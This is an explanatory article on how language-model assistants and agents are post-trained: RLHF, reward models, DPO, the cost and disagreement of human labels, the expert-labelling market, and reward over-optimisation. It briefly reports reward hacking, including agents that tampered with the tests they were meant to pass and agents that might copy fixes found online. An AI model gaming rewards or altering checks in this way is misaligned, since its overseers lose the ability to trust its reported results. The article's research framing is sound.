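# The cost of human feedback and the scarcity of verifiable rewards in aligning language-model agents

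## How assistants are trained and what a training signal must provide

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers train it only to predict the next token, using an enormous body of text mostly from the web. The result is a base model. In post-training, they then turn the base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT, or into an agent, which is a language model that acts over many steps to complete a task, using tools or working with a person.

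Post-training needs some signal of what counts as good behaviour. Developers most trust human judgement, which is expensive, and automatic checking against a known answer or test, which many tasks do not allow. Because both are in short supply, researchers have looked for substitutes, including judgements by other models, written grading criteria, existing human-written text, and users' reactions in conversations.

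### Learning from demonstrations

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect of post-training by comparing two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders, much as a cluttered web page might. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, answers in two sentences.

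Web text also contains plenty that nobody wants from an assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Post-training therefore has to select among things the model can already produce, and it needs a signal to guide the selection.

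The simplest training signal is a demonstration, an example of good behaviour for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts paired with good responses and continue next-token training on them. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, but developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens from it so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict users' questions.

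Researchers disagree about how many demonstrations this takes. The paper *LIMA* hypothesized that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment only teaches it which format to use, so a small set of examples should be enough. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model's style a great deal and raise its scores on some chat benchmarks, but he denies that the gains carry over reliably to harder skills. He also points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems changes far more than style.

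### Preference pairs and the reward model

Another limit of demonstrations is that somebody must be able to write a good answer. Judging which of two answers is better is often easier. A preference pair records such a judgement as two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one. The rejected response is also an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration lacks.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such pairs in two steps. Developers first train a reward model on the judgements to score new outputs. They then train the policy (the model under training, seen as a rule for choosing the next output) to produce outputs that score well.

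The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that people choose between two responses with a probability that depends only on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

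Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give even odds; a gap of 1 means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the data, where $y_w$ is the response people preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. If the model puts a pair in the right order with a gap of 1, the loss is about 0.31. In the wrong order with the same gap it is about 1.31. Because only gaps enter the formula, adding a constant to every score changes nothing: the scores order the responses to a prompt, and they have no natural zero.

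The policy then trains towards this objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. Its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. A response that is now ten times as likely as at the start is penalized by about $2.3\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

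The penalty is there because the reward model gives only a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. Its scores are most reliable for outputs like those it was trained on. A policy that moves far from those outputs can find text that scores highly without being good. Further training then raises the proxy reward while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

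Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, expresses the reward in terms of the best policy $\pi$ under this objective. The reward equals $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so that term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. Substituting this expression for $r$ in the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss on the policy itself, so developers can train directly on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

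DPO saves computing and engineering. It does not save labels, since somebody still has to say which response is better.

### InstructGPT and its successors

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for training assistants. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The demonstrations covered 12,725 training prompts, but this figure somewhat overstates the writing involved, because the team made several data points out of some instructions by resampling the examples in them. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens for contractor-written prompts.

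To train the reward model, the contractors ranked answers to 33,207 prompts. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The reinforcement learning then used 31,144 prompts with no human labels, since the reward model scored the answers. RLHF saves human effort because people judge only a limited number of outputs, and a model trained on their judgements scores as many more as training requires.

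On prompts from customers whose prompts were not in the training data, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

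But the signal was noisier than the results might suggest. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor, so the data mostly don't show where people disagreed. The contractors also hadn't written the prompts, so they had to guess what a customer wanted, following instructions from OpenAI's researchers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned the preferences of this particular group, not "human values" in general.

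When asked what happens if one fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges like this partly because they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

Developers have since expanded the recipe considerably. DPO became common in openly released models from late 2023. Tülu 3, published by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them written by other language models, and about a million preference pairs. It also added a stage of training on verifiable rewards, which are scores a program computes by checking an output against a known answer, a test or a rule.

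That last stage was small in Tülu 3, at about 10,000 prompts. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it central to its reasoning model R1, but by Lambert's figures the reinforcement learning still took only 147,000 GPU hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. Its share of training compute has been growing since. In 2026, several developers train specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills into one model. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Each specialist needs a training signal for its own domain.

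### Fixed data, fresh data and long tasks

Training signals also differ in when they are produced. Offline data, such as text from archived web pages or preference pairs collected last year, exist before training starts and don't change with the policy's behavior. On-policy data are outputs sampled from the current policy, together with any feedback on them.

RLHF in its original form uses both new and older outputs. The policy produces new outputs during reinforcement learning, but the reward model that scores them learned from older ones. For InstructGPT, most of the comparisons were between answers from the supervised models that preceded reinforcement learning. Standard DPO trains only on a fixed set of pairs.

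Developers pay for a fixed set of labels only once, but as the policy improves, it makes new kinds of mistakes that the old labels do not cover. Meta addressed this in its Llama 2 chat models by collecting new preference data over repeated rounds of RLHF as the models improved. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) call this crucial for keeping the reward models within the range of outputs they can judge.

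Length matters as well. InstructGPT met a prompt, wrote one response, received one score, and the episode was over. For an agent, each action changes what comes next: a command returns an error message, or a user replies with a correction. In the standard notation of reinforcement learning, the agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

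where $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The single answer is the case $T = 1$. With larger $T$ the object to judge is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task, with every output, tool call and result. For a coding agent that means every command, file inspection, test run, network access and edit.

A reward given only at the end does not show which of the agent's steps earned it, and it may not show whether the work was honest. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), points out that tests on the final code cannot show whether an agent fixed a bug itself or found the official fix online and copied it.

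### Three demands on a reward signal

The same paper is about verifiers, which are the programs, models or people that check an output and issue the reward. The Qwen Team argue that for coding agents, checking a solution is becoming harder than finding one, which reverses an old intuition in computing. Models readily produce complicated solutions, but people's intentions remain hard to specify. Someone who asks for software often cannot say everything they expect of it until they see a version that gets something wrong.

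They ask three things of a reward signal:

- **Scalability**: developers can produce the signal cheaply, in the quantity that training requires.
- **Faithfulness**: the signal reflects what the user really intends, and not some narrow substitute for it.
- **Robustness**: its verdicts hold up across varied and adversarial inputs, and go on holding up as the policy gets better at earning reward.

A training signal must also be robust, because training searches for whatever scores well. A grader may judge ordinary outputs correctly but misjudge others, and a strong enough policy will find the ones it misjudges. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing the intended task.

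The Qwen Team argues that most existing signals meet only two of the demands. Automated tests are cheap to run and fairly hard to fool, but they check only a small part of what the user wanted. Language models acting as judges are also cheap and can capture much more of the intent, but a policy can learn to exploit them as it improves. Expert reviewers understand the intent and are hard to game, but there are too few of them to grade all the output that training produces.

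This is the paper's own scheme, drawn up for coding, and its verdicts are judgements of degree. Tests are robust only by comparison, since the same paper describes agents that tampered with the tests they were meant to pass. Human review is also less consistent than the scheme implies. The contractors who compared outputs for InstructGPT disagreed about a quarter of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues cite an earlier summarisation project in which the researchers themselves agreed with one another no more often. Presumably some of this disagreement is error and some comes from people wanting different things, which no verifier can resolve.

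Still, the scheme makes it easier to see what developers give up when they use a cheap signal. It also bears on cost over time. The Qwen Team conclude that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows stronger, so developers have to keep rebuilding their verifiers. If they are right, developers choosing among tests, judges, reviewers and cheaper substitutes have to consider which signals are available for which tasks and what each costs, including the cost of renewing it.

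## What one human judgement costs

When developers pay for a human judgement, they mostly pay for somebody's time. The bill for a set of comparisons is

$$C = N \times k \times \frac{t}{60} \times w \;+\; F$$

Here $N$ is the number of items, $k$ the number of people who judge each item, $t$ the minutes one judgement takes, and $w$ the hourly wage. $F$ is the cost of recruiting the raters, training them and checking their work.

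Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons of short chat answers and pays three crowd workers $15 an hour to judge each one. If a judgement takes two minutes, the work takes 10,000 hours and costs $150,000, not counting recruiting, training and checking. If the answers are instead about tax law or radiology, and only a specialist can tell which is better, the cost is much higher. With one specialist per comparison, taking 20 minutes at $111 an hour, the work takes about 33,300 hours and costs $3.7 million. These times and wages are illustrative assumptions.

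The expert plan costs about 25 times as much per comparison ($37 against $1.50), although it needs only a third as many judgements. The wage is 7.4 times higher and the time ten times longer, so here the slow reading raises the cost more than the high pay does. Long reading times would also make it expensive to have people review the long records that agents produce.

### Published prices

Few developers publish what they pay for labels. Most available figures come from research papers, and the researchers arrived at them in quite different ways.

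*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the most direct estimate of what one human judgement costs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators checked pairs of responses over about nine months to build a preference dataset for the company Skywork AI. The paper estimates that each pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took ten seconds to five minutes.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) estimates the cost from a price list instead. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 for every 50 words. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so one comparison would cost $0.67, over ten times the paper's estimate for a label from a language model.

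Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, needed a price per sample for an experiment on how best to spend a fixed budget. They took the amount that a 2022 project by Ganguli and colleagues had spent on crowd workers, at least $60,000, and divided it by the number of samples. This gives about $1.55 per sample using the count in the 2022 paper, or about $1.30 using the larger count in the public release. They chose $1.30 and call it a replication cost, meaning what somebody would plausibly pay to commission similar data.

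*HRLAIF*, a 2024 paper on AI feedback, gives a price of 6.3 yuan for three raters, or roughly 90 US cents.

| Source | Date | Price | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2025 | $0.10 to $0.70 a pair | Estimate from their own annotation project |
| Lee and colleagues | 2024 | $0.67 a comparison | List price per word, times average length |
| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | $1.30 a sample | Labour cost of a 2022 project, divided by its samples |
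| *HRLAIF* | 2024 | 6.3 yuan an item | Price for three raters |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what counts as one judgement. The *HRLAIF* price covers judgements from three people, so each one costs about 30 cents, well inside the Skywork range. Ganguli and colleagues paid workers to hold whole conversations with a model and try to draw harmful replies out of it, which is much more work than comparing two answers. So $1.30 may well be too high for a plain comparison, even though it covers only labour.

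The Google figure varies with the length of the text but not its difficulty. At the same rate, a comparison that required reading 3,000 words would cost $6.60, whether the text concerned a family quarrel or a patent. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of training annotators and the difference in pay between experts and crowd workers.

Several things kept the Skywork price low. Language models checked many of the factual pairs in advance, and annotators could use search engines and chatbots. Annotators also discarded pairs they couldn't decide, and some of the paper's authors helped with the annotation without pay. If the slowest pairs were also the most expensive, the top price works out to $8.40 an hour, which is low for work that includes checking facts and code.

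All of these prices are for fairly short material that people without special qualifications can judge. They suggest that $1.50 for three crowd judgements is about right, but they don't help in assessing the $37 price of an expert comparison.

### How many comparisons developers need

A low price per comparison helps less if training needs many comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human preference data at several budgets, and had a language model compare the results with reference answers. At their price, $1,000 buys 769 comparisons. Models trained on 769 or fewer comparisons from Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset changed little in general helpfulness. The human data became competitive with model-generated data only at 10,000 comparisons, which cost $13,000.

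Buying a small number of labels can even make a model worse. One of the three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, could already summarize passably, and its summaries won 41% of comparisons before any training. After 230 human-labelled examples, the rate fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 examples, or $7,800, to get back to the starting point, and 12,000 to reach 53%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disturbs a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two models could hardly summarize at all, so they had little skill to disturb.

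Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, whereas OpenAI had trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Meta's annotators wrote the prompts themselves, chose between two responses and marked how much better the chosen one was. Touvron and colleagues give no price in the Llama 2 paper, but an often-repeated outside estimate is $8 million, or about $5.60 a comparison. At $15 an hour, that would pay for 22 minutes' work, so if the estimate is roughly right, Meta was paying for long conversations, higher wages or substantial overhead.

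The number of judgements is also a poor guide to their value. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting set, their reward model hardly improved. With 290,000 carefully curated pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. They found human-labelled pairs that the current reward model got wrong, then looked for similar pairs to label next. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and models handled the other tens of millions.

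They also work through a budget of $50,000. At an assumed $0.50 each, 100,000 human labels would use all of it. They propose instead buying 50,000 human labels and 500,000 labels from language models at $0.05 each. This also costs exactly $50,000, which leaves nothing for the automatic filtering of several million further pairs included in the same plan.

### Disagreement between raters

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. For *Human or Synthetic?*, two authors labelled the same 50 comparisons in each of the paper's two tasks. They agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. The paper also cites 63% agreement for Anthropic's widely used helpfulness data.

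Two people who flipped coins would agree half the time, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater chooses each option. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two authors' agreement scored 0.58 on helpfulness and 0.21 on summaries. The summary score is based on 60% observed agreement over only 50 items, so that percentage could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction.

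Two raters can agree and both be wrong, so their rate of agreement differs from their accuracy. If every comparison has one right answer and each rater independently finds it with probability $p$, two raters agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. Raters who are right 70% of the time therefore agree only 58% of the time. Under the same assumptions, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors would mean that each was right about 84% of the time.

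Under the same assumptions, developers can buy accuracy by taking a majority vote. Three raters give the right verdict with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is 78% when each is right 70% of the time. With five raters it is 84%, and with seven 87%.

In the crowd plan, each extra rater costs $50,000. Going from one rater to three costs $100,000 and corrects about 8,400 of the 100,000 labels, or about $12 per corrected label. Going from three to five costs another $100,000 and corrects about 5,300 more, or about $19 per corrected label.

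The developer could instead spend the $150,000 on 300,000 comparisons and have one person judge each. This may be the better use of the money for training a reward model. Random mistakes pull the estimated preferences towards even odds but don't reverse them, so with enough similar examples the model can still learn which answers people favour. A test set or a rare kind of prompt has too few similar examples to make up for a wrong label, so the vote is worth more there.

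### When raters share a bias

The voting figures depend on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that the same thing, perhaps a confident tone, misleads every rater on 30% of the items, and that every rater gets the other 70% right. A majority vote is then right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater, however many raters vote.

In a milder and probably more realistic case, raters are right 80% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where something misleads them. The average is again 70%. Three votes now give 76% and five give 79%, but no panel, however large, gets past about 81%, because a larger panel is more likely to be wrong on the misleading items. The extra raters also make the wrong labels look more trustworthy, since the panel agrees on them.

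Length is a likely example. Lee and colleagues found that 73% of the time, people preferred summaries from a model trained with RLHF to summaries from the same model before reinforcement learning. The RLHF summaries tended to be longer, and the figure fell to 61% when the team used a statistical model to estimate the result for summaries of equal length. They call the correction imperfect, and a longer summary may be better if it covers more of the post. Still, a developer who saw only the votes could not tell how much of the preference was for length.

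Other disagreements have no right answer. Liu and colleagues repeatedly found pairs of responses that differed in tone, or in how much detail or caution a reader might want, and trained annotators could not settle them. A vote on such a pair records the majority's taste, which may be what the developer wants, but it hides that a large minority would have chosen the other response.

Better tools can help where the difficulty is factual. Liu and colleagues had people without language-model tools relabel pairs the project had already verified. Their labels matched the verified ones on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while a combination of models and human guidance matched on 93% and 84%. The comparison somewhat favours the combination, because the people who made the verified labels had also used such tools. If raters all consult the same model, they may also copy its mistakes,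 in which case three votes provide little more information than one.

### The market for expert labour

When raters disagree because they don't know the subject, developers can hire people who do, and a small industry now supplies them. Scale AI and Surge AI are among the larger firms, but Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, has the best-documented finances. It began as a recruitment business and now finds doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals to write training data for AI developers and judge their models' outputs.

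Pay varies widely by profession. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives top rates at Mercor of $45 an hour for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (October 2026) reported a higher top rate elsewhere in the market. These are advertised maximums, and average pay is presumably lower. The $111 in the expert plan is an ordinary professional rate by comparison.

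High hourly rates also don't mean full-time work. In February, Mercor was paying more than 30,000 contractors a total of over $1.5 million a day, or about $50 each a day, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), Mercor's chief executive, Foody, now claims a network of more than five million experts, but most of them can be doing very little paid work at any one time.

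Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in Weinberg and Hornstein's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, large general-purpose models that others build on. In November, Foody claimed sales of $250 million for the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*.

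Contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. By mid-2026, their pay came to more than $4 million a day. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the documents that Weinberg and Hornstein saw, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds and reports that Mercor's gross margin rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

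The buyer therefore pays about one and a half times what the expert earns for each hour of work. If the expert in the earlier example receives $111 an hour, 100,000 comparisons cost about $5.5 million rather than $3.7 million. The difference covers recruiting and managing people, Mercor's other costs, and its profit. The developer still has to write the guidelines and decide whether the labels are any good.

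### Working conditions and the quality of labels

Paying an expert's rate doesn't guarantee that the expert makes the judgement. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique the AI, and a spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some of them doing so. The buyer then pays an expert's rate for a judgement that a model could have supplied for cents, and mistakes it for independent human evidence.

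Business Insider surveyed more than 60 data labellers around the world and found that the work could bring in thousands of dollars a month but was often monotonous and chaotic, and sometimes draining. In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, former Mercor employees (not contractors) anonymously described teams that stayed at their desks until 2 a.m. to finish badly conceived projects under unrealistic deadlines.

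Tired raters working from hurried instructions probably make more mistakes. Where the instructions are unclear to everyone, raters may also make the same mistakes. But the reporters described working conditions, and none of them measured the effect on the labels.

### Labels and computing

Human data can cost more or less than training compute, depending on which labels and which compute are compared. DeepSeek's R1 is a useful reference point because its GPU hours are public. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, its 147,000 hours of reinforcement learning would cost about $294,000, and its 2.8 million hours of pretraining would cost about $5.6 million.

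The crowd plan costs $150,000, about half as much as the reinforcement learning. At the expert's own wage, the expert plan costs nearly 13 times as much as the reinforcement learning, and adding an agency's share brings it to about the cost of pretraining. Human judgement can therefore easily be the larger expense in post-training for specialist work, though it need not be for casual chat.

The yardstick omits much of the computing cost, since developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. For a developer that spent ten times as much on pretraining, even the expert labels would be cheap by comparison. Mercor's revenue doesn't settle the question for the whole industry either, because the company sells material for testing models as well as for training them.

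## Why agents and repeated training need more human feedback

The prices above are for reading a short answer once. An agent's work takes longer to read, and developers need new labels as training changes the policy.

### Reading time

The time people need to review a trajectory depends heavily on the task. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on model judges, reports an average of about 20 minutes for a customer-service conversation and 30 minutes for a data-science coding task. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers of industrial agents took 8 to 12 minutes, but they already had a model's guess at the type of error and its location. For long computer-use tasks, the annotation vendor behind *AgentHorizon* (2026) reported 1.7 hours for the first review and 1.2 hours for the second.

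At $111 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $37, the same as the expert comparison priced earlier, and a 1.7-hour review costs $189. The 1.7-hour figure comes from building a test set. A wrong label does more damage there than in training data, so developers could probably accept quicker reviews for training.

Some records are too long to read in full at a reasonable price. The failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, average 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens. At three words to every four tokens, that is roughly 49,000 words, which would cost about $107 at Google Cloud's rate of 11 cents per 50 words. In that study, Claude Opus 4.6 first marked likely errors, and annotators then checked them against the record. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gave annotators suggestions from three models. Such suggestions save time, but annotators who start from them may miss whatever the models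 missed.

### One verdict for many steps

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one bit when the agent succeeds half the time and only 0.29 bits when it succeeds 5% of the time. Picking out one faulty step among 120 equally likely ones takes about 6.9 bits, so no single verdict can do it, however carefully the reviewer reads.

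Reinforcement learning on such verdicts applies them to the whole trajectory. In a common method, the policy attempts each task several times, and training changes it in proportion to

$$A(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the reward for trajectory $\tau$ minus the group's average reward, $h_t$ is everything that happened before action $a_t$, and $\theta$ is the policy's weights. The same $A(\tau)$ multiplies every term, so if an agent takes 29 sensible steps towards booking a flight and then charges the wrong card, training lowers the probability of all 30 actions.

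Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. Many attempts partly solve this problem, because good steps appear more often in successful runs. But hard tasks provide few successes to learn from. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified setting that a policy with success rate $\varepsilon$ needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of the update reliably. At a 2% success rate, that is around 50 attempts, and at $37 each the verdicts would cost $1,850.

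Developers can ask reviewers to name the step that went wrong, but this is hard to judge. The *TRAJDEBUG* annotators had to find the earliest step that directly caused the failure, which meant imagining how the run would have gone if the agent had acted differently. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science did similar work. Pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and 38% of pairs differed by more than 20 steps.

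If every failure had one true cause and annotators rarely made the same mistake, 40% agreement would mean that each annotator found the cause about 63% of the time. Some failures presumably have several causes, in which case some of the disagreement isn't error.

### Over-optimisation

Even accurate labels lose value as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

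They define the policy's distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ governs how fast it rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Its curve is $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, with different constants. Under both methods the gold reward rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy reward keeps going up.

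The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d^*$. It returns to the starting model's level at $e$ (about 2.7) times that distance. If the reward peaks at a distance of 4, a policy that continues to 11 has lost the whole gain, even though its proxy scores have risen steadily. The formula was fitted to experiments, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails very close to the starting model.

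Part of the shortfall comes from noise, since choosing the highest-scoring outputs also favours those the proxy happens to overrate. Under simple assumptions, noise would slow the rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that more length is always better, and the policy may then write answers past the point where length helps.

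In their experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, though they caution that this could depend on the training settings. Training directly on preference pairs does not avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality.

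### More labels or newer labels

Training a reward model on more comparisons raises the gold reward curve. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved with more data beyond that. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve gold reward, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did substantially better. They found no simple formula for how the amount of data affects gold reward.

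Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the results closely, while a straight line in $M$ fitted badly. The square-root fit stayed close even when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

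Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the best gain by only about 41% under the idealised law. At $37 per comparison, the cost rises from $37,000 to $37 million. The law also implies that developers should let the policy move further from its starting point only in proportion to $\log M$. But Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose all the comparisons in advance. They leave adaptive collection for future work, along with tests on human preferences and on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

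Developers can instead collect labels in rounds, each on the current policy's outputs, as Meta did for Llama 2. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by splitting the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stretches, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

Under Gao and colleagues' formula, at the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds would give 69% more gold reward than one, and four rounds would give 139% more. If every round needs a full batch of labels, two rounds double the labeling cost and four quadruple it. Fresh labels can therefore be worth more than a larger stock of old ones, but their benefit also grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment, and they expect the formula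 to fail when the rounds become very short.

### Updating a proxy with expert critiques

If experts must keep judging new outputs, developers need to get more from each judgement. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks that experts can judge well but not at the rate training produces outputs. Their basic loop has four steps:

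1. Train the policy against a proxy reward model.
2. Stop when it starts to over-optimise, which shows up as falling expert scores.
3. Collect the expert's written critiques of the policy's current outputs.
4. Update the proxy with these critiques and resume training.

A strong language model took the place of the human expert. In one setting, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. For each output, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score out of 100. The proxy was built on the same model as the policy, so it was a much weaker judge than the expert.

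Ye and Benton report the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{direct}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

These are average expert scores for the policy a method produces, for the starting policy, and for a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 expert gradings. It raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, so recovering 35% of the gap on stories is a gain of about 14 points.

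They also trained against the proxy without updating it and used expert scores only to find the best stopping point. This recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on research plans.

The cheapest updates changed only the proxy's prompt, not its weights (in-context learning). In the main version, a strong model compared ten of the expert's gradings with the proxy's and wrote a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for the proxy to follow. On stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 50 times fewer expert gradings than direct training. On research plans, it also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert gradings, but this was no better than using the proxy's original prompt.

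The rubrics needed very little feedback. Most of the gradings were used to choose between candidate prompts and check for over-optimisation. Updates after the first hardly helped. Critiquing the outputs on which the proxy's judgements seemed least certain, or differed most from the expert's, worked no better than critiquing outputs chosen at random.

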